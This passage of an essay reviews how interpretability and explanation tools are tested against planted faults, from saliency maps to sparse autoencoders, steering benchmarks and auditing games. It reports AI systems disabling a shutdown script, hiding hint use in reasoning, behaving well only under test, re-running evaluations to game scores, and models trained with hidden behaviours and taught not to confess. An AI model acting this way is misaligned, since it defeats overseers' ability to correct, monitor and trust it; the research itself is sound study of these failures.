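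The four faults therefore weren't equally good tests of the maps' usefulness. Three produced visible errors that a tester could catch without any explanation. Developers most need a map for the fourth, the spurious background, because the model can be highly accurate as long as birds keep appearing against the sky. That fault also left the testers least certain.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In those tests the researchers knew which part of each picture to examine, whereas the loan developer doesn't know what to examine before she learns about the closed branch. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, designed an experiment around this difference. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes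 or a blurred background. For example, the model trained on hand X-rays had to estimate bone age, and the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

To confirm each fault, they added the signal to images from the other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the marked class. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if, for every signal, it happened less than 10% of the time. They then compared maps using SSIM. The results for the tag in hand X-rays follow.

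| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty model's map of an untagged image, against the normal model's | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it (first row), but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less strongly, when the model ignored it (second row). With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the value was even higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). So a developer who sees a bright tag in a map can't conclude that her model depends on it.

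The third row represents a developer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert her to the fault. This seems right for Guided Backpropagation, since the two models' maps were so similar. The other three scores are below 0.4, which counts as weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the faulty model's maps did differ from the normal one's. That difference could be a real symptom of the fault, or it could be the noise that Binder and colleagues warned about. Either way, the developer has no normal version of her model to compare it with.

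This row also describes a rather pessimistic situation, because a developer whose training data was contaminated by a hospital's tags would probably have tagged images to look at, and might notice a bright tag without having suspected one. The blur is a more serious problem because there is no distinct object to notice. The attribution methods struggled to reveal it even when the researchers looked for it directly.

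They also tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, a concept-based method called TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms than attribution. It detected the blur poorly, and the scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal any of the faults. The second method, ranking the training images by influence, did better on the blur. For all three signals, more of the top-ranked images contained the signal when the model was faulty, but the researchers had to know which signal to count.

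In another study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale as in the earlier study. Among people who got no warning about possible spurious signals, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or influential training images. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The training images also lowered the median rating of the sound model to 3, so some of the doubt they raised was not specific to the fault. Among people who had received a warning, only the group shown TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

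The 2022 paper still recommends the methods for checking a specific, visible suspicion, by taking images that contain the suspected signal and computing the attribution for the class it might favour. In the loan case, that would mean explaining low scores for applicants from the closed branch's district, since explanations for applicants elsewhere may show nothing unusual. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies with a way to compare all types of explanation when the signal is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. If so, part of the failure lay in how the earlier experiment scored the methods. But a researcher's score can pick up differences between two sets of maps that a person looking at one set would miss.

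### When two methods disagree

Without a planted fault, a developer can check one explanation method against another, but the results may disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagreed.

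The interviewees didn't mind that the raw numbers differed, because they knew that LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are different quantities. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

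$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Suppose LIME's top three features for a refused applicant are postcode (negative), income (positive) and debt (negative), while SHAP's are income (positive), postcode (negative) and time in job (negative). Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3. Sign agreement also requires the same direction, and is still 2/3. Rank agreement, which requires the same feature in the same position, is zero. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and direction, so it is zero too. The last two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the methods order a set of features chosen by the user. Here the two methods rank income and postcode in opposite orders.

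Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models of tables, text and images. On data about criminal defendants, which had seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top features that two methods have in common, was somewhat higher, but any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. The methods generally disagreed more on data about 1,000 loan applicants, which had 20 features. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

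For images, agreement between methods depended on the unit of analysis. LIME and SHAP scored large patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. Some disagreement is expected because the methods compute different things. Two methods can also agree when both are wrong, as when the gradient methods highlighted a tag that the model didn't use.

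The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 67% of the time and the product of gradient and input only 7% of the time. In about a third of cases they cited the method's theory or how recent it was as the reason, and in another third they said one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition could easily hide a fault. If LIME attributes a decision to the postcode and SHAP attributes it to debt, a sensible loan officer would find SHAP more convincing, but in the closed-branch case she would be wrong.

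Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups together as 86%, which sounds more precise than a sample of 14 people can justify.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with the developer setting how much disagreement to allow. This would spare the developer from having to choose between conflicting explanations. But she won't know whether the agreed explanation is correct unless someone also tests it on planted faults.

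### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The studies so far are several years old, and most used image classifiers that are small by current standards. They also planted very strong faults, whereas real faults can be weak. The closed branch's fault, for example, may be weak if its district supplies few applicants. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a study of text classifiers, criticises earlier work on text for using such strong faults and builds a dataset with less extreme shortcuts whose effects are known.

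Other researchers have varied the strength of the fault. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured patch in the corner of some dog pictures in a training set, then examined pictures of ships with the same patch. As the share of dog pictures with the patch rose, more of the pixels the method ranked most important fell inside the patch. This is encouraging, though the researchers already knew to look at ships with the patch.

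*Hide and Seek* (2026) tested concept-based explanations in a similar way. It planted a shortcut at four rates in classifiers of faces and everyday scenes. As a classifier relies more on the shortcut, it relies less on real concepts, so its accuracy on clean images falls and the scores for those concepts should fall too. With one version of a method called PCBM, the scores for the face classifiers instead tended to rise as clean accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.84). They were highest when the shortcut was always present and clean accuracy had collapsed, so they would have misled a developer who trusted them. On the everyday scenes, the correlation was weaker (−0.28) and not statistically significant.

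In 2019, researchers applied LRP to a classifier of horses and cars and found that the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that did indicate the class. Many people took this as proof that attribution reveals shortcuts. *Feature salience* (2026) challenges that conclusion, arguing that such explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is. A map might therefore highlight a watermark whether or not it helps with the task. The 2022 finding that maps highlighted a tag in normal models fits this account well.

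One response is to analyse maps across a whole dataset rather than one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance over the dataset and uses a statistical test to compare the rankings from three models. The developer doesn't have to name a suspected shortcut in advance, but needs several models to compare and, as in the 2022 experiment, may not have a matching one.

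### From a planted fault to a real one

Failures in these tests are stronger evidence than successes. If a method misses a blurred background that researchers are looking for, a developer who doesn't know about the blur is unlikely to find it with that method. When a method highlights a hospital tag, the developer still has to choose an image with a tag, notice the bright patch, realise that it shouldn't matter and rule out a false alarm.

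She could quickly check whether the model relies on the tag by covering it and running the model again. Anyone who already suspects the tag can run this test without an attribution map, so attribution works best where a developer needs it least. It may be more useful for suggesting what to cover. Each false alarm would then take her only a few minutes to rule out, but she would still miss faults like the blur and the wrong labels, which leave nothing conspicuous on the map.

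Participants in the two rating studies could only score pictures that someone else had selected. A developer at work can edit inputs, read the training data, ask the hospital about its scanners and spend a week on the problem, but she also has deadlines, and no researcher has told her that there may be a fault to find. Tests with planted faults can therefore show that a method is able to reveal a bug, but not how often developers would find one at work. Researchers have started to run longer investigations on language models with hidden behaviours, which give investigators more tools and much more to search.

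## Tests of language-model tools against known behaviour

Language models are easier to question than loan models. In a few minutes, the lender's developer can ask her assistant why it wrote a letter, read the reasoning it produced, or add a line to its instructions. A tool that examines the model's internals is worth learning only if it does better than these simple methods or finds something they miss. The most useful tests therefore compare a tool with a simple baseline on a task where the researchers already know the right answer.

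### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a test like this on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activity as a few active features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. To make the task hard, they included harmful requests with jailbreaks (text designed to make the model comply) and innocent requests that quoted something harmful, such as a request to count the words in the quotation. They trained their detectors on some of these disguises and tested them on different ones.

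Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe detected harmful requests in new disguises better than a detector built from a few autoencoder features. They had expected the feature-based detector to do better, because a linear probe uses the whole activation and can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. On the new disguises, the probe had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. No single feature could fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new disguises.

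The autoencoder also seems to have lost information that the probe needed. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored only about 0.1 points lower (out of 100) on the training examples than one trained on the original activations, but 4.8 points lower on the new disguises. A developer who checked only familiar examples would have missed the loss.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find a fault in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. It did so because only the harmless set contained questions. Nobody had suspected this fault, which resembled the lender's postcode fault. The researchers cleaned up the formatting before the main comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from what they had found with the autoencoder.

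But a developer may not need an autoencoder for this either. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines were about as good as autoencoders at finding spurious correlations and poor data. One method, as Smith and colleagues describe it, was to read the passages that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that adding autoencoders to a set of other detectors gave no consistent improvement. They write in a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

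Part of the problem may be that autoencoders can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data made from known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real language models may differ from this artificial data, but the same test can't be run on them because nobody has a list of their true features.

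Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued that the harmful-intent test was a poor test of autoencoders. Even a perfect autoencoder might not produce detectors that cope better with new data, he said, because the test was about whether a detector should rely on few concepts. He preferred to test cases where a person reads the features and removes the unwanted ones. In one such case, a classifier of people's biographies relied on gender, and researchers could remove the gender features without any examples labelled by gender. This seems a fairer test of interpretability, since a person has to interpret the features. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

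Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team now gives autoencoder research lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team writes that it spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and would have learned faster by testing them on real tasks than by improving their reconstruction scores. It now recommends "method minimalism", or trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's reasoning before anything more complicated. The team still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but when researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose instead.

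The team accepts that this approach might miss breakthroughs that only undirected research would produce. A developer with a faulty product has less reason to worry about that, and the advice seems right for her.

### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause of an answer

Reading a model's chain of thought needs no special software and is sometimes enough to explain its behaviour. The DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

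This explanation is convincing because the researchers tested it by changing the prompt and observing the model's behaviour. The chain of thought had only given them a hypothesis. Without the test, they would have had to trust that the model's written reasoning included whatever had influenced its decision.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model chooses C far more often with the note, the note influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the note. When Anthropic researchers ran such tests in 2025, reasoning models often used the hints without mentioning them.

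The lender's developer could do the same with her assistant by changing the district in a sample of files. If the letters changed but the reasoning never mentioned the district, she would know the reasoning was incomplete. But comparing the letters would be enough to find the district's influence. Reading the reasoning is most useful for choosing which comparison to make, and the district could have an effect even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

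She also can't assume the reasoning will stay as informative when her supplier changes the model, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

### Steering compared with prompting

For control, the obvious baseline is to tell the model what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared about a dozen methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of the layers they studied. One concept might be the Golden Gate Bridge. The model received an ordinary instruction, and each method had to make it work the concept into its answer. Another language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

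$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for making the model repeat "bridge" and ignore the question, which matches the loan developer's condition for control.

Wu and colleagues also scored most of the methods on how well they could detect a concept in a passage. A score of 0.5 is the same as guessing, and 1 is perfect.

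| Method | Detecting a concept | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | Not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
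| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Prompting steered the models best overall, and its lead was much larger on the bigger model. On the smaller one, Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, came fairly close to prompting at one layer (0.633 against 0.698). On the bigger model, prompting's score rose to about 1.07, while ReFT-r1's didn't improve. A developer using a still larger model probably shouldn't expect the other steering methods to catch up with prompting.

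The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting a concept and among the worst at steering with it. Using labelled examples to choose a better autoencoder feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. A developer may therefore find where the assistant represents an applicant's district and still be unable to use that direction to change the letters. The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because counting words reached 0.914.

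Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels may have hurt the autoencoders' performance, since the automatic labels often described particular words when the feature might represent something more abstract. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling features with tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Autoencoders then steered nearly as well as LoRA, one of the three fine-tuning methods, but still less well than prompting.

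This improvement suggests that the original result was partly due to the labels. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only features that looked likely to affect the model's output, and of those, at most the 50 that best matched a tag. A developer usually starts with a particular behaviour she wants to change, and can't switch to another because it has a good feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because companies train these models to follow instructions. It is unfair for comparing research methods, but that doesn't matter to the lender. If adding "never mention the applicant's district" to the prompt works, her developer doesn't need another method.

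Steering is easier to justify where instructions don't work. A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested, and asking it not to notice is unlikely to help. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discusses Anthropic's work on this problem in a Claude Sonnet model. Even there, simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

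### Automated researchers and human ideas

Fine-tuning did well on AxBench, but someone has to choose the training data. Anthropic's fellows have started giving this job to AI agents. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger study of ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination.

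For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

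A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore get 0.5. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method got zero overall if any one of them did not improve. They also hid one benchmark from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures, which is good evidence that the agents had changed the behaviour and not just learned the tests.

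For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research supplied 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on them. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Their human participants wrote down an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could test an idea, see its score and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would be about 13 points too high. The researchers add that people at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives,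 might have produced better ideas.

A fairer experiment would let people revise their ideas for as many rounds as the agents had. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs without one. But the agents in all the runs read the same earlier research, so the comparison tests only whether it matters if a person or the agent chooses the starting direction.

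The study is good evidence that developers can control a behaviour without understanding how the model produces it. The agents could make a model less sycophantic without explaining why it was sycophantic. About three quarters of their methods trained a model on text it had generated itself. Interpretability research contributed in at least one case, since some methods against jailbreaks edited an internal direction associated with refusing requests.

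The chosen methods may have damaged other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's general capabilities, but their test was too small to detect moderate losses. The chosen methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was small enough to be noise, but probably not all ten were. Before deploying the more honest assistant, the lender would want to know that it may also be worse at following instructions.

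The study also shows that reading chains of thought can help catch cheating. An automated monitor read everything the agents wrote and caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of those agents had re-run the same model to try to get a better score by chance, which one of them described as "just a lottery".

### Hunting for hidden behaviours

Debugging is harder to test than control, because the investigator shouldn't know the fault in advance. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game" in which they trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. They asked four teams who didn't know this to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded.

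*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. But Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was also a good baseline in the game. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability tools was easier than he had realised. A developer who has the training data should probably search it first, though the lender can't do this for its rented assistant.

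Four teams are too few to rank the tools, and the organisers can't repeat the game with people who know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can investigate any number of models, each time with no memory of earlier investigations. They trained versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters its users, one favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety.

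The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger technique. Every combination of behaviour, planting method and technique was used, giving 56 models.

The investigating agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

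The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tools didn't examine the model's internals. In text completion, for example, the agent gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual conversation format, and the model may then output information it has learned to withhold from users. The agent did no better than with chat alone when it wrote these texts itself, but it succeeded in 58.0% of runs when a second language model wrote a varied set for it. With two similar tools, it succeeded in 53.2% and 51.6% of runs.

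Tools that read or changed the model's internals did less well. On models trained with documents and the milder protection against confessing, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger protection, they made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, because the model confessed to faults it didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

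Averages can hide cases where a tool helps a lot. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, after features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that needed no access to the model's internals.

### Why a good tool may not help the investigator

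Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence and still not help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. For example, it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In other runs, the tool distracted the agent. When the agent had summaries of test conversations to read, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and it missed behaviours it would normally have found.

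The agent sometimes failed even after seeing good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Evidence like this is easy to connect to cheating once somebody has suggested cheating, but the agent had to think of that hypothesis itself.

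The loan developer could easily make the same mistake. A feature labelled "overdue debts" would be active in nearly any letter about a refused loan, so she would have little reason to connect it with a faulty search for another person's record. An interpretability tool may therefore be less useful to developers than its designers judge it to be. Agents more capable than Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, might close some of this gap.

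### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

Defenders of interpretability can argue that these contests favour simple methods. The researchers needed to confirm that they had planted each behaviour, so they chose behaviours that show in a model's outputs, which someone can find by asking the right question. A model that was better at hiding its behaviour might not reveal it under any prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which access to inputs and outputs wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In the discussion with Marks, one researcher accepted that simple methods answer many questions today but thought this might not last.

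Marks thinks interpretability's main value may be in cases where nobody can collect the data to separate a good mechanism from a bad one. For example, it might be hard to build a dataset that distinguishes a model that tells people the truth from one that tells them what they already believe. A linear probe needs labelled examples of both, so it can't serve as a baseline in such cases. Few tests so far resemble this, though it isn't clear how often developers will face it.

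Planted behaviours, on the other hand, may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal activity. A fault that develops gradually over ordinary training might leave no such trace. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also cautions that researchers who use models built for experiments may end up studying quirks that don't exist in the models people use.

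If planting a behaviour leaves an unusually clear trace inside the model, internal tools had an advantage in AuditBench and still did worse than text completion. That would make their poor results stronger evidence against them. But text completion made most of its gains on the models that learned from documents, where it also had an advantage, because continuing a document is close to what those models had trained on.

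The hardest models, which learned from demonstrations and had the stronger protection against confessing, are therefore probably the best guide to real faults. The average success rate across tools on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

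## Experiments with people who use the guidance and tools

A developer with good advice and a faithful tool can still miss a fault if she doesn't follow the advice, misunderstands what the tool shows her or doesn't realise that something is wrong. Researchers can measure how often people find faults with and without the advice or tool by giving it to only some of them and testing everyone on a system whose faults are already known.

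### Whether reading a code of ethics changes decisions

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, ran a similar experiment on written guidance alone. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, says its code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text in another tab.

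Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, most of which came from questions that developers had posted online. In one, the developer could download company data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Participants chose one of the two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or for professionals. In the hard drive vignette, 84% of the professionals in each group chose to stay at the office. The result didn't change when the researchers left out the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the company's page.

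The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect, though. In a vignette about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 59% of those who didn't. With groups of 49 and 56 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points lower to 31 points higher among those who saw the code. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. People may also act differently at work than they say they would in a story.

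One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars run cleanly only during inspections. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards said they would build such software, while the other students were significantly more willing to build it. Knowledge of the scandal wasn't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that a memorable case could influence developers more than a principle. For example, a paragraph about a lender's closed branch might help the next team building a loan model more than an instruction to check for spurious correlations.

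A code of ethics only partly resembles technical guidance. Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, describes the code as aspirational guidance to help people deliberate, not a rigid set of rules. The developer in the hard drive story already understands both of her options. She could learn something new from technical advice, for example that an average can hide a large effect on a small slice of the data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about Google's advice on sensitivity analysis or unit tests. It is more relevant to recommendations that read like principles, such as treating interpretability as a core part of the user experience. A direct test would be to give Google's page to half of a group of developers, give everyone the same faulty model and count the faults each half found.

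### Data scientists with additive models and SHAP

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave data scientists a model with known problems and watched them use an interpretability tool on it. Five of the six authors worked at Microsoft Research, and one of the two tools was Microsoft's InterpretML, so the team had little reason to exaggerate that tool's failures.

Researchers first interviewed six data scientists about the problems they faced at work, then built those problems into census data from 1994. Eleven people at a large technology company each received a printed tutorial and a notebook containing the data, an interpretability tool and a model trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used InterpretML's additive model, in which each feature has its own graph. The other five used SHAP to explain a model built from boosted decision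 trees.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average age | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Listed "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate kinds of job | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included two columns with the same information about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Divided weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
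| Out-of-date data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today | 10 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model by looking at 20 of its errors | 8 |

Participants hardly needed a tool to find the last two problems, because the questions strongly hinted at them. The other four problems were faults in the data, and participants noticed them in 11 of 44 possible cases (25%), even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing.

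The missing ages most closely resemble the lender's postcode fault, because in both cases the model learns a pattern created by a quirk of record-keeping. The missing ages produced a sharp spike at age 38 in the graph, and the researchers asked participants directly about the relationship between age and income. One participant who saw the spike answered, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that the result matched SHAP's and said they were completely confident. But the test used the same altered data as the model, so its result was bound to match.

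Some participants trusted the tools because other people did. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. But two participants more or less gave up on their tools because the explanations were less clear than they had expected.

These sessions had no comparison group, so they can't show whether people would have found more faults without the tools. The detection rate may also depend on the setting. Baghele (2021) repeated the exercise with ten participants and home-equity credit data for a master's thesis at the Dutch bank ING, *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*. Nine of the ten noticed the spike caused by missing values, and one proposed removing the affected records and refitting the model, which is what the lender's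 developer should do. But only one participant noticed the duplicate categories, and only two noticed the redundant features.

Baghele's participants were also much less willing to deploy the model, rating it 2.85 out of 7 on average. Some complained about its accuracy, and some wanted to ask the business whether the explanations made sense. The difference between nine in ten and four in eleven is large, but with samples this small it could come from the data, the participants or the procedure. Baghele had people think aloud as they answered, which may have made them voice doubts they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

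### Reading the charts correctly

In a larger test, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. Participants saw prepared charts from one of the two tools. For about half of them, the researchers scrambled the feature names in two of the three kinds of chart, so that the least important features appeared most important.

The researchers asked what the score on each chart represented. For charts explaining a single prediction, 5.6% of participants described it accurately, compared with 1.9% for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half had no correct idea and often mistook the score for the model's prediction. The rest gave a partial answer or repeated the label on the axis.

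This was a strict standard, because a person can see which bar is longest without being able to define its units. But the units matter when a developer decides how serious a fault is. SHAP often reports credits for a classifier in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of approval and the probability of refusal. If the postcode has a credit of −1, it lowers an applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 27%, but from 95% only to 87%. A developer who takes −1 for a fixed loss of probability will misjudge both cases.

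People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, felt more confident and found the task less demanding. This supports choosing readable models, but the two groups saw different models as well as different charts, and Microsoft has a stake in the result.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were paying some attention to the content. But they were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to mention a suspicion and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated the model as more ready for deployment than not. One participant with scrambled charts explained that a college education, a full-time job and a marriage would naturally lead to a high income. This explanation is sensible, but it came from the participant's own knowledge and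 not from the model.

In comparisons the researchers hadn't planned, people with more machine learning experience read the charts better and gave lower deployment ratings. Experienced people may simply be warier of deploying anything.

Better explanations might avoid some of these difficulties. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, designed a method around how people explain things to each other. It reports the weight of evidence, which measures how much more likely some evidence $e$ is if a hypothesis $h$ is true than if it is false:

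$$\text{woe}(h:e) = \log\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Adding this to the log-odds of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence gives the log-odds afterwards. Suppose 10% of borrowers default, and a missed payment is four times as common among those who default as among those who don't. The odds of default start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 9, so a borrower who has missed a payment has a 31% chance of defaulting. Someone who forgot the 10% default rate would say 80%.

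Most of the ten practitioners who tried the method could use it to answer questions about a model, but some struggled with the starting probabilities. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude that even experienced practitioners need a well-designed tutorial. Their study was meant to find out which form of the tool people preferred and had no comparison group, so it is evidence that people can use such explanations, but not that the explanations help them find more faults.

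### Ready-made explanations against working it out

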